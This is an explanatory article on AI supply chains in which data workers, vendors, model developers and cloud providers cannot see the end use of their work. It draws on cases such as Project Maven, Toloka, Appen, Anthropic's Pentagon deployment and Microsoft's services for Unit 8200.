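# AI development in which contributors cannot see the end use

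## What does it mean to build part of an AI system without knowing its use?

Few organisations build an AI system alone. One firm collects and labels data, another trains a model on it, and others adapt that model to a particular trade and fit it into the product a customer buys. Cloud companies rent out the computers on which all this runs. Researchers call this an AI supply chain. Many of its contributors, the people and firms that supply the parts, do not know the end use, meaning what the finished system does and for whom.

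This division of labour is fairly recent. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early machine learning was mostly done within single organisations, where one team (often one researcher) did everything from collecting the data to testing the model. Outsourcing began with data labelling, through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It sped up after 2022, when businesses could build on general-purpose models, which were not made for any one end use, instead of training their own. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues regard this as healthy specialisation, and for most products it is. A firm that writes software for hospitals, for example, has little reason to train a language model from scratch. But whenever work passes from one organisation to another, information about its purpose can fail to be passed on.

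### One chain, from the label to the power plant

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) gives the example of a power plant whose cameras detect a person at the perimeter. The software might start as academic research and become a free pretrained model in an open-source library. An integrator, the firm that assembles the parts into a working system, would then train it further on site. Adding image labellers and a firm that specialises in fine-tuning (further training an existing model on narrower data) gives a chain of seven parties: data worker, platform, data vendor, model developer, fine-tuning firm, integrator and plant. Upstream means towards the data worker, and downstream means towards the plant.

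Data workers collect, label, transcribe or rate data for pay, and often know only the task and its instructions. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project called "Spoofy Doo" on the platform of the outsourcing firm Telus, which paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Dias could not find out who wanted the videos. A worker might guess that they would train camera software, but not whether the cameras would be used to monitor a power plant or a street protest.

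The platform recruits workers and assigns them tasks, and the data vendor sells the result. Often one company does both. The vendor knows who its client is and what the data must look like, but not necessarily what the client will build.

A model developer mostly sees vendors upstream. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their training, quotes Anthropic's statement about its Claude 3 models that data work platforms engage and manage the workers on its projects. The developer may see very little of what happens downstream. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) found in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that providers of AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. A developer who gives a model away knows even less. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that the work was like making pipe-making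 machinery that somebody else then bought and used to make gun barrels.

The fine-tuning firm knows its direct customer and probably the customer's industry, in this case perimeter security. It typically knows little about how the base model was trained and tested. Engineers in this middle position may also rely on the next person in the supply chain to take responsibility. One engineer, who had assembled machine-translation demonstrations from open-source parts, told Widder and Nafus that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. The engineer also expected any engineer in the field to know about bias already.

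The integrator knows more about the end use than any other supplier because its staff have to make the system work at the plant. But not everyone in a firm shares its knowledge. A technical lead at a company that built virtual-reality software for defence clients told Widder and Nafus that programme managers act as "the buffer" between engineers and users, and described this as something of a relief. A contributor can therefore work one step from the end use and still be shielded from it. Their evidence comes from 27 interviews, so it shows how some engineers think about their place in the chain but not how common the attitude is.

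The plant knows its own purpose for the system but little about the makers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users are legally expected to manage risks that suppliers have built into the system, although suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality.

Real chains are more complicated than this line of seven. User data flows back upstream to improve models, and the set of contributors can change from one moment to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video service that calls a separate recognition service, with its own suppliers, when it detects a face. This may also bring in a third system that raises an alert, so the set of contributors depends partly on who walks past the camera.

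### How the purpose goes missing

A contributor's ignorance can have three quite different causes.

Someone who knows the purpose may withhold it from contributors, as happened with the crowdworkers who labelled images for Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage. This is compartmentalization in the strict sense, the division of work so that each contributor knows only what their own part requires. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) report in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* that many organisations treat the identity of their suppliers, and what they buy from them, as a strategic secret. Their point concerns what outsiders can learn, but workers encounter the same secrecy when they see a project nickname instead of the client's name.

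The purpose may also get lost without anyone deciding to hide it. Each contract passes on a specification without the reason for it, and after three or four contracts the reason is gone. Muldoon and colleagues attribute opacity to complexity as well as secrecy, since a single company can have hundreds of suppliers. Software engineering also contributes. Since the 1970s, engineers have split large programs into modules so that a person can work on one without attending to the details of the rest, a principle known as information hiding. This speeds up work and often improves the code, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also teaches developers to treat the people affected by a system as outside the boundary of their own module.

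The purpose may also not exist yet. A base model, a cloud service or a new training method is a general-purpose component, and its makers finish it before anyone has decided what it will do. A researcher who had developed a way to optimise models told Widder and Nafus that the possible applications were "potentially endless". Their interviewees felt that the range of uses narrows and harms become easier to see as the work gets closer to a particular deployment.

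What can be done about a contributor's ignorance of the use depends on its cause. If the client is withholding the purpose, the client could disclose it. If the purpose was lost along a chain of contracts, someone would have to pass it along with the work. If the use had not been decided when the part changed hands, the contributor could learn of it only later, by being notified or by watching how customers use the part. The three cases look much the same to the contributor, though, and one can turn into another. For example, a model released with no fixed purpose acquires one when an intelligence agency licenses it, and the agency may then keep that purpose secret.

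### How large the chains are

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, is the largest public attempt to chart these relationships. The researchers ran automated web searches, month by month from November 2022, for news of partnerships, deals and investments involving 36 major model providers. They then used a language model to extract relationships between pairs of parties from more than 13,000 documents and label each by type and direction. This produced a list of about 9,700 actors. After the researchers removed actors that appeared only once or twice, along with unclear and irrelevant entries, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained. In total, 559 companies had at least one link to another company that concerned data.

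The data contain fewer than 37,472 distinct relationships because a tie that the press reports in two different months counts as two links. They also miss some relationships, since private deals are absent, the sources are mostly in English, and coverage decreases with distance from the big model providers. The extraction seems sound. In a random sample of 50 relationships, the researchers confirmed 45 in full, could not check four because the source was unavailable, and found one error.

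The map records organisations but not individual workers, which is a more basic limit on what it can show about end use. Its entries also tend to omit the final purpose of the work. The dataset links the data vendor Scale AI to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and in each case describes the work as preparing or labelling data to train AI models. Someone who labelled that data could learn from the map which companies might have received it, but not what the models were used for.

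*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 report by Silva for the Dutch research centre SOMO, counts the firms that stand between data workers and five large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outsourcing companies and online platforms. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva compiled the list from press reports, trade union statements and company publications, and considers it likely to be incomplete. There was no official list to check it against, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta declined to disclose which annotation services they had used for their models.

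Each client uses so many suppliers that a worker who knows the platform still knows little about the customer. The relationships between clients and suppliers also change quickly. Google ended its contract with the data vendor Appen in 2024, and in 2025 it moved to cut ties with Scale AI after Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale.

### Who answers for the result

This matters largely because there is not always someone who answers for the finished system. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a mechanism in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, which weighs the account and may impose consequences. For instance, a developer might explain a system to a regulator, and the regulator might fine the developer or order a design change. On this definition, a firm can be open and well-meaning but still not accountable if no one is in a position to question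 it and act on the answer.

The many hands problem is that when many people help produce an outcome, often no one of them is responsible for all of it. Each can point to the others, and philosophers disagree about whether any of them is to blame.

Participants in a supply chain also see only part of it. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant cannot see who else is involved or what they do. Participants generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. In the power plant example, suppose each of the seven parties can see two steps along the chain in either direction. The data worker sees as far as the vendor, the plant sees back to the fine-tuning firm, and the model developer, in the middle, sees from the platform to the integrator. No party sees both the worker and the plant, and even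 if each could see three steps, only the developer would see both.

Not knowing the end use undermines risk assessment. To judge how a system might affect people, an assessor has to know both how it was built and where it will be used, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single participant knows enough about both. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues add that a firm can miss connections between suppliers further up the supply chain. If a base model and its fine-tuning data drew on the same source, the finished model may be overconfident on that material, and a firm unaware of the overlap has no reason to test for this.

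An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no contributor can be made to answer for it. A contributor's ignorance of the end use does not create a gap by itself. If the plant's cameras wrongly flag a passer-by as an intruder and the integrator accepts the blame, the passer-by has someone to hold accountable, even though a labeller in Cairo never heard of the plant. When end uses are hidden, the gap takes three forms.

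A data worker might refuse to help build a surveillance system, and an engineer might raise an alarm about one, but only if they know their work will be used for one. When they do not know, the development process loses a check that would have worked before any harm occurred.

The client knows the system's purpose but may be beyond legal reach, in another country and behind several contracts. Cobbe and colleagues describe how companies place work such as data labelling where the law exposes them to less risk, and how hard it remains to enforce rules across borders, even rules meant to apply abroad. Silva reports that when data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employers and pointed to the vendors. Those disputes were about how the workers were treated, but a client could respond the same way in a dispute over how their labels were used.

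**People harmed by an AI system cannot trace who contributed to it.** *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people get redress, describes injured people being passed from one support channel to the next while each company blames another's component. Inspecting the finished system may not help. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup, because its parts are hard to identify once it is finished. Without records, outsiders depend on luck to learn who contributed. In *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, Cox (2025) could report that workers in the Philippines classify footage for Flock, whose cameras stand in thousands of US communities, after the company accidentally exposed its training materials.

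Researchers disagree about whether such gaps can be closed. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue from a literature review and 27 expert interviews that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues start from the premise that people design these supply chains and could design them to take account of harm. The two positions overlap, since Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. Much of their argument also depends on the nature of AI agents, which courts cannot imprison and which feel no remorse. Data workers, vendors and integrators are people and firms that can explain what they did and bear consequences for it. Where a purpose was withheld or lost, they lack information that someone else in the chain has or once had.

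## How do data workers end up not knowing?

People who label images for an AI system usually don't know what the labels are for, though someone at the client nearly always does. Few clients need to make a special effort to hide the purpose, because standard practices in the labelling industry already hide it. Platforms let clients stay anonymous, projects go by nicknames, and confidentiality agreements discourage workers from discussing their tasks with each other. Most of these practices have an ordinary commercial purpose, such as keeping a new product secret from competitors, but they conceal a military customer equally well.

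News reports on the subject often run several claims together. A worker may not have known the end use, the client may have been a military or police body, and the worker's data may have gone into the system that body used. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Reporters can usually find out what workers knew, but they can rarely follow the data into a finished system. Across seven documented cases the evidence is uneven:

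| Case | Did workers know the end use? | Was the client military or police? | Did the data go into the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure Eight: overhead images for Project Maven, 2017 | No, and the firm confirmed it | Yes, with Google in between | Yes, in development, but use on missions is unproven |
| Toloka: selfies and street footage for two Russian firms, 2019–2023 | No, though many could see the client's name | No, but both firms supplied Moscow's surveillance system | Likely, though nobody has traced a particular task |
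| GeoHIVE: border crossings on satellite images | No, by one worker's account | Unproven, though the owner had such contracts | Unproven |
| Flock: US street-camera footage, 2025 | Unproven either way | No, but police use the product | Yes, in training |
| Chinese firms: video clips labelled in Kenya, 2025 | Probably not, since many did not know the company | No evidence of it | Unproven |
| Sama: violent and sexual images for OpenAI, 2022 | Unproven either way | No | OpenAI received 1,400 images, but their use is unproven |
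| Appen: language data, 2005–2020 | No, according to workers and managers | Yes for $17m of contracts, but unproven for any one worker's task | Unproven |

### Clients who stay anonymous

The evidence is strongest for Project Maven, because an employee of the data vendor confirmed what had happened. In 2019 The Intercept, a US news site, reported on emails it had obtained about Google's work for the programme. In October 2017, soon after signing a deal to build software for Maven, Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a platform for small online tasks later renamed Figure Eight. The images came from wide-area motion imagery, which films a large area continuously from above. Workers marked what was in them so that Google's software could learn to tell buildings, trees and other objects apart. Engineers improved the guidelines over the next month, and results came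 quickly. The Pentagon wanted an analyst to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, said in September 2018 that the labellers had not known they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could choose whether to identify themselves, and "most of the time, it's kept anonymous". Former workers also said they were usually told the reason for a task, for instance that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognise it, but not which company would receive the work. One remembered learning who the client was in only a handful of cases, typically academic studies.

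Any customer could therefore choose to stay anonymous, and the Pentagon's images needed no special arrangement. The emails link the labels to the development of Maven's software, but not to any particular drone mission. When The Intercept asked whether crowd workers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply. By then, Google's own staff had protested until executives promised not to renew the contract. Pleskow had heard of no discontent among the labellers, but that is weak evidence that they did not mind, because someone who had labelled images on the platform and then read about Maven in the news could not easily tell whether their tasks had been part of it.

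### Tasks too small to reveal a purpose

Workers on Toloka, a platform founded in Russia, could often see which company had requested a task but still learned little about its purpose. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) examines tasks that two Russian companies, NTechLab and Tevian, had posted there since at least 2019. Both supply software to Moscow's public camera system, which scans faces for matches with a watchlist. Workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh did the tasks, often for pennies.

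Some tasks asked for pictures of the worker's own face. One offered $0.50 for five photos from people of "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage. Face recognition tends to perform worse on these groups because older datasets mostly contain white faces. Other tasks asked workers to draw boxes around human bodies or to say what someone in a short clip was doing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How your data ends up in AI training sets* (2024) describes one clip of a man walking past a street camera in Moscow. The worker had to decide whether he "runs", "rides a bike" or performs "another action".

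A worker who answers that question has handled real surveillance footage but still cannot tell whether the answer will help a city count cyclists or help its police find a protester. Small questions are quick to teach and easy to check, so a client has good reason to divide the work this way whatever the purpose. Knowing the client's name does little to help a worker who has never heard of NTechLab. Santosh, an Indian worker whose name the Bureau changed, was troubled to learn that he might have contributed to political surveillance. He said that nobody knows how the companies use the data or what they will do with it in future.

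The surveillance is well documented. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* cites a database, kept by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, that links face recognition to the detention of 454 people who protested in 2021 against the jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OVD-Info counted at least 19 more detentions around the gatherings that followed his death in 2024.

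The reporters relied on workers' online posts to connect the tasks to the companies. The Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024), by one of the Bureau's reporters, describes the method. The team searched YouTube, Reddit and Facebook for Toloka tasks, recorded each task's client, description and posting date in a spreadsheet, and contacted hundreds of workers. The dates mattered because the European Union had sanctioned both companies in July 2023 for their part in the repression of protesters. In September 2023, two people posted screen recordings of the same NTechLab task within a day of each other, and one recording briefly showed news headlines from 4 September. The evidence against Tevian is weaker because it consists of a screenshot that a worker posted on Facebook in December 2023, which may have been old.

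Toloka replied that both companies had a contract with its Russian subsidiary, and that none of its Swiss, EU or US entities had ever served them or taken payment from them. It said the amount of work done during the months when its Russian clients were moving to a separate platform was immaterial. Yandex, the Russian technology group behind Toloka, confirmed through its Russian arm in March 2024 that it was still working with NTechLab. In 2023, NTechLab told Reuters that the Moscow metro no longer used its software and that customers manage the software independently, but it would not comment on the city's other cameras.

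The reporters established who requested the tasks. We can only infer that a given label improved the software running in Moscow, but the inference is strong because some of the clips came from the city's own cameras and the client supplied the city's software. *Serving Putin* (Arends, 2024) reports that African workers were shocked to hear that they "may have" trained the systems Russia uses against protesters. "May have" is the right wording until somebody traces a batch of labels into the software.

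### Project names and brand names

The nickname "Spoofy Doo" gave no hint of the client, and Dias found other projects that were just as opaque. For one, people in six countries had to supply ten photos and ten five-second videos of their identity documents, including passports and gun licences, against different backgrounds. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The advertisement gave no information about where the pictures would end up. Images like these could train software to detect forged passports or to produce them.

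A 2024 project paid $2 to $20 for ten videos of a child doing something such as kicking a ball or blowing out candles. Appen did not answer Dias's questions about the projects' purpose or clients.

Workers may learn no more from a requester's brand name than from a nickname. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) recalls doing tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a requester that called itself GeoHIVE. From late 2016, the work involved searching satellite and aerial images for nesting cranes, whales and, in the Galápagos, tortoises. Several years after GeoHIVE first appeared on the platform, it posted a new task that involved marking border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a sandy area with low shrubs, but the instructions gave neither the location nor a reason for the task.

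Kauffman completed a few sets, began to suspect that somebody would use the labels to catch people, and stopped. Kauffman and other workers looked into the company only after that. GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a satellite imagery firm now called Vantor. Maxar had contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense in 2019 and 2020, and in 2022 it signed one worth $202 million to serve nine US government agencies.

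These contracts make the suspicion reasonable, but no public document connects the border task to any of them. Kauffman accepts that the project might have been good. The account is also one person's memory of a task without an exact date. It does explain why people who could have looked up the owner did not. The tasks had been about wildlife and solar panels for several years, so there seemed to be nothing to investigate.

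Workers on a code-named project can still know what their work is for. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Their guides describe an excellent ChatGPT response, so the contractors know both the product and the reason for their ratings. ChatGPT's users probably do not know that contractors read their conversations, and some ask the chatbot not to share what they write. OpenAI says that it filters out personal information first but acknowledges that some gets through.

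Cox reported in 2025 that Flock finds annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The training material that Flock accidentally exposed explains how to categorise footage of people and vehicles in the United States, and an exposed online panel contained figures on the annotators' work. Police officers use Flock's cameras every day, and local forces have run numerous searches on behalf of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The labels were certainly used in training, but the labelling instructions are poor evidence of what annotators knew about Flock's customers. An annotator could have looked the company up if its name was on the job.

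### Agreements not to talk

Confidentiality agreements make it risky for a worker who has doubts about a task to ask others who have done similar ones. According to Dias, workers often have to sign such an agreement when they accept a task, and it bars them from speaking about the work outside the platform. Under Appen's terms of use, workers must not join outside groups or chats to discuss confidential information.

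Such an agreement stops workers from putting together what each of them has seen. On Toloka, one worker might draw boxes around bodies in a security-camera image of a girls' dance class, while another uploads a selfie beside a printed photo of their own face and a third labels pedestrians. Each task is puzzling alone, but together they suggest a company that builds surveillance software. The Bureau's investigation, which uncovered the link to Moscow, depended on this kind of pooling. Jasper Jackson, an editor on the investigation, said at a conference panel covered by GIJN that reporters found the story because workers were openly sharing tips about how to do the jobs.

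Workers also have practical reasons not to ask who the client is. GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* describes two reporters' investigation of Mindrift, a Toloka subsidiary that recruits people to correct and rate AI output. Most of their sources spoke anonymously, and the reporters mention non-disclosure agreements and "overt threats". Many workers had waited months for a first task. The company had removed others from the platform without notice or explanation, and some say it still owes them money.

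The two reporters concluded that the opacity of this industry was "by design", but their data do not fully support that claim. They collected 5,770 job advertisements and found that these fell into 144 distinct groups, which is good evidence that Mindrift recruited far more widely than it had work for, but little evidence of why clients go unnamed. Workers' organisations nonetheless regard the agreements themselves as a grievance, and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) lists ending them among the aims of Kenya's Data Labelers Association.

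### Middlemen

Some workers do not know which company they are working for, let alone what it is building. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China’s AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), a story for the news site Rest of World, describes a man called Ken deciding at 3 a.m. in Nairobi whether videos of breaking waves and yoga poses are in slow motion.

Kenyans who do this work for Chinese AI companies often do not know the company's name because they deal only with intermediaries, according to *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, The Decoder's summary of the story. They find the work through Google Forms and WhatsApp groups and have no formal contracts. Pay arrives through the mobile money service M-Pesa and can be as low as 700 shillings, about $5.42, for a shift of up to twelve hours. The summary puts the normal workload at 26,000 videos per person per day, which would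 leave less than two seconds for each video over a twelve-hour shift.

Nothing links these clips to a military or police client. Sorting videos by whether they are in slow motion sounds more like preparation for a video generator, though that is a guess. The end use would be harder to find out here than in Project Maven, where an employee of the company Figure Eight could confirm the work afterwards. A Kenyan annotator may have only a WhatsApp group to go back to. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, told Rest of World that such supply chains make accountability nearly impossible.

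US companies in Kenya generally use established outsourcing firms, which workers and journalists can at least identify and question, but secrecy is common there too. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals big tech's secretive outsourcing practices exploiting African workers* (2025) covers an earlier Rest of World investigation, which alleged that large technology companies keep these arrangements secret to distance themselves from legal and ethical obligations to the workers. This motive is much harder to prove than the secrecy.

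The purpose of the work can remain vague even when everyone knows who the client is. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed in TIME magazine that Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, labelled text for OpenAI. The text was for a safety system to make ChatGPT less toxic. Around February 2022, Sama's staff also began gathering violent and sexual images for a different OpenAI project, which Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* calls "unknown". According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the images were presumably meant to train DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, against graphic content.

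OpenAI later gave TIME a more general explanation. In a statement that appears in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid workers in Kenia to filter toxic content*, the company called classifying harmful text and images "a necessary step" in reducing such material in training data and building tools to detect it. OpenAI confirmed that it had received 1,400 images from Sama under several category codes, including one for child sexual abuse, but could not say whether the batch contained any such material. The Post Millennial's *OpenAI used Kenyan workers to filter child sex abuse bestiality material* quotes the company as saying that it never intended anyone to collect images in that category and did not need them for its filters. Sama said that after a review it had dismissed people and tightened its sales vetting.

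Sama ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. Some accounts attribute this to the traumatic nature of the work, others to worries about its legality. Nobody has shown that OpenAI hid a purpose from the workers, or that the images were used for anything other than a safety filter. The case is better evidence of a failure between client and vendor, who evidently had different understandings of what Sama's staff should collect.

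### Datasets for sale and managers who are not told

Data workers may do some tasks before there is a particular client. The Australian company Appen had its workers build a large catalogue of speech and text datasets, which it then sold to companies developing software for translation, transcription and similar jobs. A company can sell a ready-made dataset to new buyers after the people who produced it have stopped working on it.

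*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a Bureau investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, gives the fullest account of where such data can go. It found that US military agencies had awarded Appen contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Most of the money came from the Air Force or the Army's contracting arm. Work connected with the Rivet Joint, a surveillance plane that intercepts communications, accounted for $145,000. Between 2015 and 2017 Appen also had three subcontracts, valued at $287,500, to provide language data files for a project called "tactical language interpreter", and one of them mentions the Rivet Joint.

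Two of the military contracts concerned Somali, a language with little training data. Under one, Appen sold a database of transcribed telephone conversations for building speech recognition. The other was for Air Force research into "speech and audio exploitation technologies". US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007, and the monitoring group Airwars estimates that they have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there. Appen's managers thought international sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia, so they looked for Somali speakers in Kenya.

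One of those speakers was Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child and was living in the Kakuma refugee camp. On and off between 2015 and 2018, he transcribed and translated Somali recordings for Appen. He typed out every interruption and background noise, sometimes replaying a sentence three or four times. The recordings came in fragments of a couple of minutes, perhaps a conversation in a market and then somebody complaining about security in the city. He and his friends asked each other what it was all about but never found out. Another Somali transcriber, Hassan, said that Appen's staff "were secretive about the ultimate goal" and passed on only the instructions for each task.

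The reporters could not show that Ismail's transcripts, or any other particular worker's task, went to a military client. Appen's data has also gone to commercial customers, including Apple, so a recording from Kakuma could have been used for a voice assistant, a spy plane, or both. The reporters also could not establish what the Air Force did with the data. It may have used the data to process intercepted speech, test a new capability, or train the crew. Most of the military units that received freedom of information requests did not respond or found no relevant records, and one sent 720 fully redacted pages. Appen did not respond to requests for comment, and Britain's Ministry of Defence, which operates three of the planes, declined to comment.

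Appen was also secretive within its own offices. All nine former managers who spoke to the reporters said the company closely guarded the specifics of its military projects. Will, who ran teams of Somali workers, understood the technical aims but did not always know why a client needed the data or how the client would use it. He knew that some of his projects were for military agencies, and he generally thought they were helpful and peaceful. On one project, though, he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers.

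Asking a manager would therefore not always have helped the workers, since a manager like Will had little to tell them. Ismail also had no obvious way to ask, because Appen's platform did not even show him the project manager's name.

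## Can suppliers of models and cloud services see how they are used?

Ismail could not see what happened to his transcripts after he submitted them. A company that runs an AI model or rents out computers is better placed to see how its product is used, because the product creates records while the customer uses it. Whether the company can read those records depends on whose machines hold them and on what it has promised the customer. In two well-documented cases, Microsoft's services for the Israeli military and Anthropic's for the Pentagon, the supplier saw little of the use that later caused trouble.

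### What each form of delivery leaves visible

| Where the product runs | What records exist | What the supplier can read |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own service | Accounts, bills, prompts and answers | Potentially everything, within its privacy terms |
| Another firm's platform | Much the same, but the platform may hold them | Whatever the platform passes on |
| A classified network | Prompts, answers and sometimes risk scores, on the government's side | Feedback that the customer chooses to give |
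| The customer's own servers | Whatever the customer logs | Licences, invoices and requests for support |
| Anywhere, from downloaded model weights | Whatever the user logs | Download counts at most |

A developer that hosts its own model receives all prompts on its own computers and can keep them. Both software and people can read these records. OpenAI's contractors, for example, read real ChatGPT conversations. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, has safeguards that detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

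Even then, the developer has to infer the purpose from the text. A request to match names with addresses could come from a charity planning a mailing or a police force planning arrests. A business that builds its own product on the model may send only fragments.

Cloud companies know how much a customer stores, in which country, and which services it pays for. They also hold the customer's files, but they may have promised not to open them, and the customer can encrypt them with keys the company does not have.

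When a model runs inside another firm's product, its developer deals mainly with that firm. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, builds custom software for each client, and language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of an application (Albergotti, 2026, *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*). Palantir supplies the rest, which would show what the application is for.

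Suppliers can see even less on classified networks. Since March 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, so a record of risky use may well exist, but only on the customer's side. The district court found that Anthropic can read neither the scores nor the prompts, and that the monitor cannot block anything. Once a model is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the Pentagon, which was a purely contractual limit.

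Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model offline, where the developer cannot see the prompts. A licence may forbid weapons work, but the developer would learn of a breach only if somebody reported it or the user made it public.

### Fine-tuning firms and sellers of training environments

To do its work, a fine-tuning firm has to know which base model it is adapting and what behaviour the customer wants. The training examples often reveal the customer's line of work as well. Thousands of radio intercepts, for instance, would suggest a military or intelligence use. But the examples do not show whom the customer will use the model on, and the firm can fulfil the contract without knowing that. If the firm then hosts the model, it can keep logs like any other host, but if it hands over the finished weights, it sees nothing more unless the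 customer comes back for changes.

Some firms sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. An environment might be a copy of an online shop or a customer database, with tasks to complete and a program that scores the result. The seller needs to know which skills to cover and how the agent will click, type or call other programs. It doesn't need to know the model's name, and it cannot foresee every job the model will do. An agent that has practised looking up records in a customer database could later work for a help desk or an immigration agency.

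A seller that runs the environment on its own servers would see how an unreleased model behaves there, which is commercially sensitive but doesn't indicate who will use the model. Often the seller can't learn the model's purpose because nobody has decided it yet, and a developer who was asked might truthfully answer "general use".

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

By May 2025, Microsoft's employees and the press were asking whether its Azure cloud and AI services were helping the Israeli military harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence of this or of any breach of its terms. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what happened on the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

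The use that The Guardian reported on 6 August took place in Microsoft's own data centres, so it fell outside both blind spots. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was reportedly using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had intercepted in Gaza and the West Bank. *‘A million calls an hour’*, AURDIP's repost of the article, says the unit used Azure because its leaders had concluded that the military's servers lacked the space and computing power for an entire population's calls. Microsoft's engineers developed extra layers of security for the system, following the unit's instructions.

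The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) adds that the storage reportedly began in 2022, in an area of Azure set aside for the unit. Leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

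Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Nobody had opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The records still supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

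Business records of this kind can show that a military customer stores an enormous amount of data in a particular country, but not whether the data are phone calls, satellite pictures or backups, unless somebody mentioned it in an email. Microsoft therefore acted without having looked at the data it was accused of storing. A supplier that has promised not to read a customer's files can still ask the customer to explain them, and Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

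The first review had also drawn on Microsoft's documents and staff, and it had found nothing. At least some of the billing records must already have existed by then. The allegation Microsoft received in August was much more precise, naming a unit, a service and a type of data. Smith said The Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore learned what was in the storage it supplied, or enough to act on, from journalists.

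Some people inside Microsoft may have known more than its headquarters did. According to The Decoder's summary, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use. The subsidiary's head left after the investigation, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft says that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store. As at Appen, it may be too simple to ask what "the company" could see, because an engineer who secures a system to a client's instructions can know things that the chief executive does not.

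Security clearances can widen that gap, because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may be legally unable to tell headquarters what a project is for. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that when Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026, its new measures included changes to how it oversees such employees. The company also promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and opened a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. The factual findings had not changed since September, and nobody had yet examined the data.

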